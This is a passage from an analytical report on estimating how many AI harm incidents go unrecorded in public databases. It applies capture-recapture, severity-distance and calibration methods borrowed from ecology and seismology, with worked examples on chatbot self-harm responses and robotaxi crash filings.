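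The estimate also depends on how AI use is distributed across the bands. If the four bands had 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of AI use instead of 25% each, and all incidents in the nearest band were reported, the total would be 40 / 0.4 = 100, and 25% of the incidents would be missing. Much of the apparent fall-off would then reflect lower AI use, as it did when the comparison of Africa with the rest of the world switched from population to AI users.

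Mistakes in the location field also change the estimate. If listing incidents under the developer's country put five incidents from the second band in the nearest one, the counts would be 45, 15, 10 and 5. The estimated total would rise from 160 to 180, and the unrecorded fraction from 53% to 58%.

These errors are small next to the uncertainty about p₁. For tornadoes, a city full of witnesses is a plausible reference zone. The United States is the obvious equivalent for AI incidents because it has many of the leading developers and much of the technology press, but its record is clearly incomplete for some harms. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave millions of bad responses in US self-harm conversations in 2025, while the AIID had only 12 corresponding entries, although many of those responses may not have led to harm.

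A narrower reference class is probably more realistic, such as deaths in robotaxi crashes in large US cities. Police attend these crashes and local reporters follow them closely. But we can't estimate how many wrongful loan rejections are missing from how completely robotaxi deaths are reported, so each kind of harm needs its own reference class.

Ecologists often measure detection on the survey line instead of assuming it. *Extending density surface models to include multiple and double-observer survey data* describes a design in which two people watch independently, and each one's sightings are used to estimate how often the other detects an animal. If the second observer sees 15 of the 50 porpoises that the first saw on the line, the second observer's detection rate there is about 30%.

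For AI incidents, an intensive search of the nearest band can at least set an upper limit on p₁. If editors searched court records and local newspapers and found 40 incidents beyond the original 40, the database could have held at most half of the band's incidents. If harm per use were equal in all bands, the total would be at least 320.

### Does harm itself change with distance?

The calculation attributes any drop in recorded incidents to weaker recording, but harm itself may be rarer or more common in distant places. Robotaxis operate in relatively few cities, so most countries have no robotaxi crashes to report. Other harms may be more common in distant places. People there may use chatbots in languages with weaker safeguards, and a hospital with few specialists may rely more heavily on a diagnostic model than one where a doctor checks every result.

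The same four counts fit all of these possibilities. In the table, AI use is equal across the bands and the nearest band is complete. Only the number of incidents per unit of AI use differs.

| Band | Recorded | Incidents if harm per use is constant | Incidents if it falls with distance | Incidents if it rises with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
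| Third | 10 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Farthest | 5 | 40 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 75 | 160 | 75 | 280 |
| Unrecorded | | 53% | 0% | 73% |

Ecologists have this problem with chance sightings of animals reported by the public. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) uses koalas as an example. Few sightings far from roads may mean that koalas prefer to be near roads, or only that people are usually near roads when they see them. Sightings alone therefore can't show whether koalas avoid roads. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) explains that this is because the density of animals and the chance of a record enter the model only as a product, as N and p do in a database count.

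One reply is that an analyst can model exposure and harm explicitly. For band i, the expected number of recorded incidents is

nᵢ = Eᵢ × hᵢ × pᵢ,

where Eᵢ is the amount of AI use, hᵢ is the number of incidents per unit of use, and pᵢ is the recording probability. Separate data on Eᵢ, such as the number of chatbot users or the number of kilometres driven by automated cars, remove one of the three unknowns. The product of hᵢ and pᵢ remains.

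The koala example also shows when a model can separate where koalas live from where people see them. Suppose that elevation affects only where koalas live, and closeness to a road affects only whether anyone sees them. An analyst can then use the sightings to estimate how koala density changes with elevation, but still not how many koalas there are. For AI incidents, the analyst would need some factors that mainly affect whether incidents happen and others that mainly affect whether they are recorded. The number of local journalists probably affects recording much more than harm, while the age of a car's software affects the chance of a crash more than it affects press interest.

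Many variables can affect both the number of incidents and the share that gets reported. A rich country has more journalists than a poor one, but it also has different AI products and stricter regulators. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) warns that its model alone cannot determine whether a variable affects reporting or the true count. The analyst has to decide, or add other information, such as complete counts for some places. Modelling exposure is therefore a good reply to the part of the objection about how much AI people use, but not to the part about how dangerous each use is.

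That second part requires observations from outside the database. *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data* (2013), a study of whooping cranes, points out that records of where people saw an animal contain no information about how often they failed to see one. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) combines such casual records with systematic surveys, in which researchers visit chosen sites and note whether each species is present.

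An AI equivalent would be a survey that asks users in every band the same questions about harm. It would not have to count every incident, because the relative rates are enough to estimate hᵢ. If 2% of users in the nearest band and 4% in the farthest had lost money to a deepfake scam, and the nearest band's 40 recorded scams were complete, the farthest band should have had 80. Its 5 recorded scams would then be 6% of the total, instead of the 12.5% implied by equal rates. Such a survey works for harms that people notice, such as scams, but rejected loan applicants would not know whether an AI had harmed them.

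A search of distant sources could also test the assumption of constant harm. If researchers searched the farthest band closely and found 60 incidents where the model estimated 40, then either the nearest band was incomplete or harm was more common far away. Finding only 10 would be harder to interpret, because the search might have missed the rest.

### When recording depends on severity and distance

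Fatal incidents are probably reported at greater distances than minor ones. In Casolino's newspapers, events with large death tolls made up a growing share of articles as distance increased. A model that includes both severity and distance could use more of the information in a database than a model that includes only one of them.

Seismologists have a well-developed version of this method. Schorlemmer and Woessner (2008), in *Probability of Detecting an Earthquake*, used past earthquakes to calculate each station's chance of detecting an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. They then combined these chances to find how likely the whole network was to miss an earthquake. For AI incidents, news outlets could take the place of stations. If three outlets independently had a 30%, 20% and 10% chance of covering an incident, the chance of at least one covering it would be 1 − 0.7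 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. But outlets copy each other and miss the same kinds of incidents, so the true chance would usually be lower.

With less detailed data, an analyst could use a single formula for the recording probability p of an incident that harms s people in band d, counting the nearest band as 0:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × log(s) − c × d.

Here *a* sets the overall level, *b* is the effect of severity, and *c* is the effect of distance. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident harming one person in the nearest band has an even chance of entering the database. Suppose also that the odds quadruple with each tenfold increase in the number of people harmed and fall to a third with each step to a more distant band.

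| People harmed | Nearest band | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 10 | 80% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 100 | 94% | 84% | 64% | 37% |

Suppose each band has 1,000 incidents harming one person, 200 harming ten and 40 harming a hundred, for a total of 4,960 across the four bands. From the nearest band to the farthest, the database would have about 698, 398, 187 and 76 entries, or 27% of the total. An analyst who ignored severity and assumed the nearest band was complete would estimate 2,790 incidents, little more than half the true number. For incidents that harmed a hundred people, the same assumption gives an estimate of about 150, close to the true number of 160. The most severe incidents in the nearest band are therefore the best reference.

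The joint model can also correct the counts of smaller incidents. From the nearest distance band to the second, entries drop by half for one-person incidents but by only a tenth for hundred-person incidents. Under this formula, distance matters little when an incident is almost certain to be recorded and a lot when recording is unlikely. The steepness of the fall-off at each severity therefore indicates how complete the record is at that severity.

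This inference depends on the formula. If each step outward halved the recording probability at every severity, the fall-off would be equally steep for all incidents, and the analyst could not learn anything about completeness by comparing severities. The formula also assumes that recording approaches 100% for severe incidents nearby. Suppose companies conceal half of all incidents through confidential settlements, regardless of severity or distance. Every count in the database would halve, but the ratios between them would not change, so the analyst would fit the same curve and estimate 2,480 incidents instead of 4,960.

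Anderson and colleagues found another difficulty when they split their tornado data by strength, which the Fujita scale rates from F0 to F5 based on damage. They expected weak tornadoes to go unreported more often than strong ones in sparsely populated counties. The table gives their estimates of the reporting rate in the least populated county of each area.

| Area | Weak tornadoes (F0–F1) | Strong tornadoes (F2–F5) |
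|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 40% | over 99% |
| Champaign, Illinois | 34% | over 99% |
| Des Moines | 36% | over 99% |
| Oklahoma City | 62% | 22% |
| Tulsa | 28% | 17% |

The two Oklahoma areas show the reverse of the expected pattern. Anderson and colleagues suspect that people reported the strong tornadoes there but rated many of them too low. A powerful tornado that crosses an empty field leaves little damage to rate, so it enters the database as a weak one, which lowers the count of strong tornadoes and raises the count of weak ones.

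Potvin and colleagues found the same reversal across the central United States. The database had 53% as many F0 tornadoes as the model estimated, but only 34% as many rated F2 or higher. Average recorded strength fell in the emptiest areas, whereas it would have risen if observers there had missed only the weaker tornadoes. Path length followed the expected pattern, with the database containing 42% of the estimated number of tornadoes with paths of up to a mile and 56% of those with paths over five miles. Length seems to be easier to judge than strength where there are few buildings.

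AI incidents could have the same problem. If a benefits system wrongly cuts off 500 families in a remote district, the only article may describe one of them, and the database will then record one victim. A similar failure near a national newspaper might lead to an investigation that finds all 500. Large incidents would then seem to become rarer with distance because the distant ones were recorded as small, and the joint model would misestimate the effect of severity. A measure of severity that a distant reporter can establish as easily as a local one would reduce this error. The number of deaths is probably a better measure for this purpose than the number of people affected, but using it leaves fewer incidents to analyse.

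To estimate a total from this model, an analyst would need data on AI use in each band and some evidence of how harmful that use is. The analyst would also need an independent list of incidents, such as hospital or court records, to check how many are in the database. That list should include minor and severe incidents from both near and distant places, because a check on severe American incidents alone would not test the model's estimates for the others. The counts may also be too small. Dividing the AIID's roughly 60 African incidents equally into three levels of severity would leave about 20 at each level, and random variation alone would give each of those counts an error of about 22%. Separating the incidents by type, such as deepfakes and car crashes, would increase the percentage error further.

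## Estimating missing events from repeated reports and overlapping lists

The severity and distance methods both make assumptions about the incidents themselves, such as that their sizes follow a regular curve or that harm per use is the same everywhere. Methods based on repetition instead assume that several people or programs each had a separate chance to record an incident. The overlap between their records then indicates how many incidents they all missed.

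### From one report to none

Suppose a database contains 85 incidents: 60 with one report, 20 with two, 4 with three and 1 with four. Since most have only one, many other incidents probably had none. The simplest way to estimate how many is to assume that reports arrive at random and that every incident has the same expected number of them, λ. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k reports is

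P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!.

Incidents with zero reports are not in the database, so the analyst fits a zero-truncated Poisson model, which uses only counts of one or more. In this model, the number of incidents with two reports divided by the number with one is λ/2. Here that ratio is 20/60, so λ is about 0.67. The chance that an incident gets no report is e^(−0.67), or about 51%. The 85 recorded incidents are therefore about 49% of the total, so the total is about 175 and about 90 are missing.

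In reality, a robotaxi death may attract hundreds of articles, while a wrongly cancelled benefit rarely attracts one. The statistician Anne Chao derived an estimate that allows for such differences. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the numbers of incidents with zero, one and two reports. If all incidents share the same λ, these are proportional to 1, λ and λ²/2, so f₀ equals f₁² / (2 × f₂). If λ varies between incidents, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that f₀ must be at least that large on average:

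f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂).

In the example, 60² / (2 × 20) is again 90, but now 90 is a minimum.

The true number of missing incidents can be much higher than the lower bound. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous incidents that average two reports each and 1,000 obscure ones that average 0.1. The database should then have about 118 incidents with one report and 32 with two, which gives a lower bound of about 220 missing incidents. The actual number is about 920, nearly all of them obscure. Adding another 5,000 incidents that nobody could report, such as undetectable errors in credit scores, would not change f₁, f₂ or the bound.

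### Duplicate complaints about fallen trees

City governments have a similar problem when they rely on residents to report hazards such as fallen trees. A district with few complaints may have few hazards, or its residents may be slow to report them. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg used duplicate complaints to distinguish these explanations. The city doesn't know when a tree fell, but after the first complaint it knows that the hazard exists. The rate of further complaints before the city deals with it depends on how readily residents report hazards, not on how often trees fall.

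Suppose each known hazard attracts an average of 0.5 further complaints a day in one district and 0.1 in another. If residents complain at the same rate before the first complaint as after it, the first complaint takes an average of 2 days in the first district and 10 in the second. Suppose also that each hazard lasts ten days before a neighbour clears it without telling the city. Residents would report 1 − e^(−0.5 × 10), or 99%, of the hazards in the first district and 1 − e^(−0.1 × 10), or 63%, in the second. If the city has heard of 99 hazards in the first district and 63 in the second, each district had about 100.

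Liu, Bhandaram and Garg applied their method to resident reports from New York and Chicago and found that people reported hazards substantially faster in some neighbourhoods than in others.

For AI incidents, later articles about the same incident could take the place of duplicate complaints, but the method assumes that the first report does not change the rate of later ones. That is plausible when two people pass the same fallen tree and complain separately, but journalists read one another's work, and the first article often prompts the rest. If one reporter uncovers a wrongful arrest after a year and twenty outlets repeat the story the next day, an analyst using this method would conclude that such arrests become news almost immediately.

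### What report counts measure in AI databases

The AIID had 4,743 reports on 962 incidents in March 2025, according to Richards and colleagues, or about 4.9 per incident. A zero-truncated Poisson model fitted to that average gives each incident a less than 1% chance of having no reports, which implies that only about seven incidents are missing. That estimate is implausibly low, and the model clearly doesn't fit the data. One incident had 58 reports, which would be practically impossible if the expected number were 4.9 for every incident. The 48 incidents with tagged public responses averaged 13 reports each, compared with 4.5 for the others.

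Chao's bound allows for some incidents getting more attention than others, but it still requires reports of the same incident to arrive independently. In the AIID, a single prolific contributor often submits many of an incident's reports. One such contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything new or interesting, or when they ran out of time. Because the number of reports depends partly on when a contributor stops searching, the researchers decided not to use it as a key factor in their analysis.

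Some reports are also copies of others. Cook and Weidmann argue in *Lost in Aggregation* that datasets on protests and conflict should keep the information from each report instead of merging it into one summary per event. Analysts can then use the reports as repeated measurements of the same event, but they must first remove copies, such as a news agency's story that several outlets reprinted. Even the remaining reports may come from few sources. The nine articles in their data on a 2005 protest in Osh, Kyrgyzstan, came from only three sources, and five were from BBC Monitoring.

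AIM may record one incident as several entries. Mengesha and colleagues explain that it processes news in a rolling four-day window, so related articles that appear more than four days apart may end up in separate events. Articles about an incident often appear months or years later, for example when a court case ends. AIM later compares events with similar existing entries, which should rejoin some of them, but Mengesha and colleagues still expect the window to have a real effect on incident counts.

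Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) warn in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* that the AIID editors' manual matching of reports to incidents may introduce inconsistencies. In one of their examples, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to another, 24 were sent to hospital, so a careless reader could mistake them for reports of two accidents. The researchers tested programs that rank existing incidents by their similarity to a new report. Using the full text as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points on average.

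Small changes of these kinds greatly affect Chao's bound because it depends on the square of f₁. The table starts from the earlier example, in which 60 incidents were reported once and 20 were reported twice.

| Change to the data | Incidents with one report | Incidents with two | Estimated minimum missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 90 |
| A contributor searches for and finds a second article on 30 of the single-report incidents | 30 | 50 | 9 |
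| The analyst removes reprints, which leaves 10 of the pairs with one report | 70 | 10 | 245 |
| The database splits 10 of the pairs into separate entries | 80 | 10 | 320 |

The number of incidents missing from the database is the same in every row. The bound is no longer guaranteed to be a minimum, and an analyst can't tell whether 90 is too high or too low without knowing how many reports came from deliberate searches, how many are copies and how many incidents are split.

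A better measure would be the number of people who independently discovered each incident. The AIID's data includes the date of each submission and, unless it was anonymous, the contributor's name, so an analyst could count how many people submitted an incident before it appeared in the database. This would exclude the later searches for more articles. But a few contributors send most of the submissions, so too few incidents may have two independent discoverers for a reliable estimate.

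### The overlap between two lists

An analyst can compare two databases instead of counting reports within one. The method comes from ecology, and Cook and colleagues explain it with fish in a pond. A researcher nets some fish, marks them, releases them and casts the net again. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the pond.

With incidents, appearing in database A takes the place of the mark. Suppose A has n₁ incidents, B has n₂, and m of them are in both. If A is equally likely to have an incident whether or not B has it, then A's share of B's incidents, m / n₂, should be about the same as its share of all incidents, n₁ / N. Solving for N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate,

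N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two lists have 300 and 200 incidents and share 60, the estimated total, N, is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000. Together, the lists contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, so an estimated 560, or 56%, are in neither.

Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives 991 here, with a 95% range of about 807 to 1,175. That range covers only random variation and assumes, among other things, that the analyst has matched the two lists correctly. Suppose 60 of the 300 entries in A are fragments of incidents that A already has under another entry, and none of them match anything in B. A then has only 240 distinct incidents, and the estimate falls from 1,000 to 800. Failing to recognize that differently worded entries in A and B describe the same incident also makes the estimate too high, because it lowers m.

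Both lists must also cover the same kind of event. If an analyst compares the whole AIID with only AIM's incidents, the AIID's near harms will look like incidents that AIM missed. One database might also have a single entry for a scandal like the Dutch benefits case that Paeth and colleagues discuss, while the other has an entry for each family.

### When both lists favour the same incidents

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is usually too low if some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 200 conspicuous incidents and 800 obscure ones, and two databases each record 60% of the conspicuous incidents and 10% of the obscure ones, without influencing each other. Each database would contain 200 incidents, and about 80 would appear in both. The estimate would be about 200 × 200 / 80 = 500, half the true total of 1,000.

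| | Incidents that occurred | In A | In B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 200 | 120 | 120 | 72 | 200 |
| Obscure | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 800 |
| All together | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 500 |

The combined estimate is only half the true number, because the overlap consists mostly of conspicuous incidents and makes both databases look more complete than they are. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer. An analyst could divide AI incidents by country, language, type of harm and whether a famous company was involved. This works only if the groups account for most of the difference in visibility and each group still has enough incidents that appear in both databases. The expected overlap for obscure incidents is 8, but chance could easily make it 5, which would raise the estimate from 800 to 1,280, or 11, which would lower it to 582.

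Conflict researchers have the same problem with news agencies, which all tend to report the deadliest events. Hendrix and Salehyan (2015) discussed how to treat event data as a mark-recapture problem. Instead of using separate groups, Cook and colleagues' method models why each source misses events. It estimates the chance that an event occurred in a particular place and period, and the chance that each source failed to report it. The chance of a source missing an event can depend on factors such as the distance to its nearest office. After accounting for these factors, the model treats the sources as independent. If one source misses 40% of events in a capital city and another misses 50%, then 20% of events there (0.4 × 0.5) appear in neither source. In a remote province, where the sources miss 80% and 90%, that share rises to 72%.

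Cook and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and applied it to repression in Africa. In one simulation, one source missed roughly 35% of events and the other roughly 20%, and some of the factors that affected whether an event occurred also affected whether it was missed. The confidence interval from an ordinary regression on the combined reports never contained the true effect. Combining the sources reduced the number of missing events but did not remove the bias.

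Their method also assumes that no source reports an event that didn't happen. For AI incidents, false allegations and harms that had nothing to do with AI would violate this assumption. The estimate depends on including the right factors in the model. If both sources avoid stories that might offend the same government, but the model accounts only for distance, they will miss the same events more often than the model predicts.

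An analyst who can't measure such dependence can still calculate how much it would change the estimate. In the example with lists of 300 and 200, 240 incidents are only in A, 140 are only in B and 60 are in both. If the lists are independent, the estimated number in neither is 240 × 140 / 60 = 560. If the odds of being in B are twice as high for incidents in A as for incidents not in A, the estimate doubles to 1,120.

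| Odds of being in B if A has the incident, compared with if A doesn't | Incidents in neither | Total | Unrecorded fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 280 | 720 | 39% |
| Equal | 560 | 1,000 | 56% |
| Twice as high | 1,120 | 1,560 | 72% |
| Five times as high | 2,800 | 3,240 | 86% |

All four rows are consistent with the same two lists. Choosing one would require separate knowledge of how the databases find incidents.

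For AI databases, that knowledge points mostly to the lower rows. Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the AIID and AIM draw on substantially overlapping sources. AIM uses what the OECD calls "reputable international news outlets", and most AIID reports are news articles in English. Some differences in coverage reduce the overlap. For example, the AIID's search for incidents in Kosovo added entries that AIM is unlikely to have.

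Some incidents, however, cannot appear in either database. Suppose there are 3,000 incidents that no outlet covers, in addition to the 1,000 in the original example. Neither list changes, so the estimate stays at 1,000. But the true total is now 4,000, of which only 440 are recorded, so 89% of incidents are unrecorded instead of 56%.

In terms of the formula n = N × c × r, a quarter of the incidents became public (c = 0.25), and the two databases together captured 44% of those (r = 0.44). Comparing two lists that rely on the news can at best estimate r, not c, so the result estimates only the number of incidents that became public, not the total. If each database captured every published incident, the two would overlap completely and the method would estimate that no incidents were missing, even though three quarters never became public.

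### Adding a third list

A third list can reveal dependence between the other two. Suppose list C comes from court records and has 156 incidents, including 44 of the 440 in A or B, or 10%. If C is equally likely to include the incidents that A and B both missed, then its other 112 incidents are 10% of those, and A and B missed 1,120. The total is then 1,560, not the 1,000 estimated from A and B alone. That estimate was too low because A and B share more incidents than they would if they were independent.

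Usually C will depend on A or B as well. Statisticians handle this with log-linear models, which describe the logarithm of the number of incidents in each combination of lists as a sum of effects. Each list has an effect for its size, and each pair can have an effect for its tendency to include the same incidents. Three lists produce seven observable counts. In the example, these could be:

| Lists that include the incident | Incidents |
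|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 |
| A and B only | 54 |
| A and C only | 24 |
| B and C only | 14 |
| A only | 216 |
| B only | 126 |
| C only | 112 |

The fullest usable model has seven parameters: one overall level, three list sizes and three pair effects. It therefore fits the seven counts exactly, and the number in no list is

(ABC × A × B × C) / (AB × AC × BC),

where each group of letters stands for the number of incidents in exactly those lists. Here that is (6 × 216 × 126 × 112) / (54 × 24 × 14) = 1,008. Adding the 552 recorded incidents gives 1,560 again.

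The model has to assume that the dependence between A and B is the same for incidents in C as for those outside it. The data can't test this, because the test would require the number of incidents in no list, the quantity being estimated. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts. If the three lists had shared 3 incidents instead of 6, and the other counts were the same, the estimated number in no list would be 504. If they had shared 9, it would be 1,512.

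The closest use of these methods in AI research seems to be on the logs of AI agents, not on incident databases. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used log-linear models on three incomplete logs to estimate how many of an agent's actions were missing from all of them. Theodoro could check the estimates because the true number was known. The 95% interval contained the true number in 95% of runs when simulated losses affected each record separately, but in only 19% when all three logs were good in some sessions and poor in others. In another test, where the logs had to be matched by what the records described instead of by an exact identifier, the interval contained the true number in 30% of runs.

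AI incident databases are likely to have both problems. A slow news week or a secretive company may keep an incident out of the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM alike, much as a bad session affected all three logs. The databases also have no shared identifier for most incidents, so analysts must match entries by their descriptions and articles. Using all three databases could correct for entries copied from one to another, but not for a bias common to all three, such as one caused by relying on journalists.

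Theodoro mentions alternatives that set a limit on how strongly two lists depend on each other and give a range for the total. For AI incidents, reporting a range seems more honest than reporting a single number, though someone still has to choose the limit. A better third list would come from a source that does not depend on journalists, such as hospital records or the reports that some companies must file by law, but it would help only with the kinds of harm it covers.

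### What the merged collection implies

The merged collection from Allmendinger and colleagues is the best available starting point because they have already matched entries across all three databases. Of its 9,001 incidents, 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC combined. The other 6,129 come only from AIM, because when an AIM entry duplicated one of the 2,872, the researchers merged it into that incident. The estimate depends on how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM, which these totals do not show.

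It is still possible to calculate what each possible overlap would imply. The following figures are an illustration, not a result from Allmendinger and colleagues. Let q be the share of the 2,872 incidents that AIM also has. Treating the AIID and AIAAIC as one list and AIM as the other, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate becomes

N = 2,872 + 6,129 / q.

| Share of AIID and AIAAIC incidents also in AIM (q) | Estimated total | Missing from all three databases | Unrecorded fraction |
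|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11,044 | 2,043 | 18% |
| 50% | 15,130 | 6,129 | 41% |
| 25% | 27,388 | 18,387 | 67% |
| 10% | 64,162 | 55,161 | 86% |

Counting the matches in the underlying records would show which row applies, but the count depends on the matching rules. The researchers first joined entries that shared an article link or an AIID identifier. For the rest, they looked for similar titles and summaries among entries dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model decided which described the same incident. The model was told to keep entries separate when unsure, because a wrong match erases an incident while a missed match only leaves a duplicate. That rule is sensible for building a collection, but it makes q too low and the estimated total too high.

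The 45-day limit may have the same effect. The AIID dates an entry by when the incident happened, while AIM uses the date of the news report. If a newspaper reveals a wrongful arrest six months after it happened, the two entries' dates will be too far apart for the similarity search to match them, although a shared article could still connect them.

The reasons to think the estimate is too low are probably stronger. Prominent incidents are more likely to be in all the databases, and the databases draw on many of the same outlets. If q were 50% and an incident's odds of being in AIM were three times as high when it was also in the AIID or AIAAIC, the number missing from all three would be 18,387 instead of 6,129, and the total would be 27,388.

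The estimate also leaves out incidents that never became public. If the 50% row were correct for public incidents, and one in five incidents becomes public, about 76,000 incidents would have occurred and 88% of them would be unrecorded. The one-in-five figure is hypothetical, and no amount of matching between these three databases could produce an estimate of the true share.

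## Comparing database counts with fuller records of the same harms

Analysts can't tell how many incidents never became public by comparing news-based databases with one another. But for some kinds of harm, companies, courts or victims have supplied a fuller record that does not depend on journalists. An analyst can measure the recording probability, p, directly by looking for each case from that record in an incident database. This is called calibration, and researchers have done it for conflict data using military logs.

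### Looking up each case

Suppose a regulator's list has 500 robotaxi crashes, and an incident database has 20 for the same cities, dates and definition of a crash. Of those 20, 16 are also on the regulator's list. The estimate of p is the share of listed crashes that the database also has, 16 / 500 = 3.2%. Dividing 20 by 500 would give 4%, which is too high because four of the 20 are not on the regulator's list. The list has 16 of the database's 20 crashes, which suggests that it contains about 80% of all crashes and that the true total is about 625. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate again, but with one list that does not come from the news.

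The same matches show how p varies with severity.

| Severity | On the regulator's list | Also in the database | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 400 | 3 | 0.75% |
| Minor injury | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| Serious injury or death | 20 | 8 | 40% |

If the database has four serious crashes from a city the regulator doesn't cover, the analyst can estimate that about ten occurred there, provided the press is equally attentive in both cities. Grouping the crashes by place instead of severity would show how p changes with distance.

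Small numbers of matches limit both uses. When p is low, its relative standard error is about 1 / √m, where m is the number of matches. With three matches, the error is 58%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 matches, which requires a list of 10,000 cases if p is 1%.

### Self-harm conversations with chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues had no list of cases behind their estimates of bad chatbot responses in US self-harm conversations, about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They built these totals from the following inputs:

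| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 |
| Share of those users in the United States | about 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots | about 75%, falling to about 60% |
| Weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent | about 0.15% |
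| Share of responses that were undesirable | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |

The 0.15% comes from an update OpenAI published in October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues approximated the last row from the same update's results for three versions of ChatGPT's model.

For January 2024, the calculation gives 140 million × 18% / 75%, or about 34 million US chatbot users. If 0.15% of them had such a conversation each week, there were about 50,000 conversations a week, and a 60% failure rate gives about 30,000 bad responses. By December 2025 there were about 243 million US users and 365,000 such conversations a week, but the failure rate had fallen to 8%, which gives about 29,000 bad responses. The total for 2025 is higher than for 2024 mainly because usage grew for seven months before the failure rate fell.

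Mengesha and colleagues used their judgement to set an uncertainty factor of two for their harm estimates, which gives a 95% range of 2 to 8 million for 2025. The calculation may overstate the number of bad responses because it applies failure rates that OpenAI measured on "challenging" conversations to all conversations about suicide. It may also understate the number because it counts one conversation per user per week. It also assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, but Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025 and is popular with teenagers, may well behave differently.

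The AIID has 12 matching entries for 2025, or three for every million bad responses. Those entries represent 10,014 to 110,025 harms, which would be 0.25% to 2.8% of the 4 million bad responses. Counting harms instead of entries therefore raises the apparent recording probability by a factor of up to 9,000.

Neither figure is a sound estimate of p. Six of the entries describe individual people, three describe safety tests and three are composites. One composite is based on OpenAI's own statement, so including it would partly compare OpenAI's figures with themselves. The six individual cases are the best candidates for matching, and they give a rate of 1.5 per million. But these people died, harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts, while the 4 million are conversations in which a chatbot answered badly. Nobody knows how many of those conversations led to an injury or a death, so this rate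 does not measure how often such outcomes enter the AIID.

Such a comparison needs a lot of data cleaning. A language model found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's AIM, but only three individual incidents remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates.

OpenAI published percentages rather than individual cases, so an analyst can't look up the conversations in the AIID or group them by severity or place. The comparison therefore can't test a severity or distance model.

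### Crashes of automated vehicles

Crash reports do allow matching. Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds and the crash met one of several criteria, including a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, and certain property damage. Robotaxis have many sensors and transmit their data, so operators usually learn of minor collisions too.

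One crash can lead to several filings. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) began with 3,773 filings covering crashes up to August 2026. Merging duplicates and dropping cases in parking lots or without an engaged system left 2,668 distinct incidents, and checking the written descriptions reduced the count to 2,450. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) found 1,493 unique crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, of which 1,003 involved light vehicles and happened before 2025.

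*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found 75 AIID incidents involving autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. Even if all 75 were crashes that companies had to report, they would be 7.5% of the 1,003. The true share must be lower, because some of the 75 happened before the reporting order and others involved Teslas under human supervision.

Limiting the comparison to one company gives a closer match. In Jang's data, Waymo had 455 crashes without a human driver or remote operator between 2021 and 2024. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo* page lists at least 19 incidents across all years, including seven collisions. Judging by their dates and ID numbers, three of those collisions fall in 2021–2024. That gives a p of about 0.7%, with a range of 0.1% to 1.9% from random variation alone. This count may be missing some entries, and nobody has checked the three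 against the filings. One of the three covers two collisions with the same tow truck, which the filings may list separately.

The other 12 incidents include a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, cars honking all night in a parking area, and at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses, recorded as one entry. Most would not count as crashes under NHTSA's order, so the AIID includes incidents that the regulator's list would leave out. AIM also combines several events into one entry. OECD's *Tesla and Waymo Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes and Disruptions* (2026) covers numerous crashes in Austin and a disrupted construction site in Nashville.

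These filings are probably the best available test of a severity model. Of Jang's 2,450 crashes, 319 caused at least a minor injury or set off an airbag. Suppose the AIID had 12 of those and 8 of the other 2,131. It would have recorded 3.8% of the more serious crashes and 0.4% of the rest. An analyst could fit a severity model to the AIID's entries alone and check whether it predicts a total near 2,450. Twenty entries would be too few for a reliable fit, so the test would need a larger database such as AIM, with duplicates and composites carefully removed.

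Tows are a poor measure of crash severity for robotaxis, because operators tow them whenever they can't resume driving themselves, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Injuries are a better measure, but about half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, with no passengers who could be injured.

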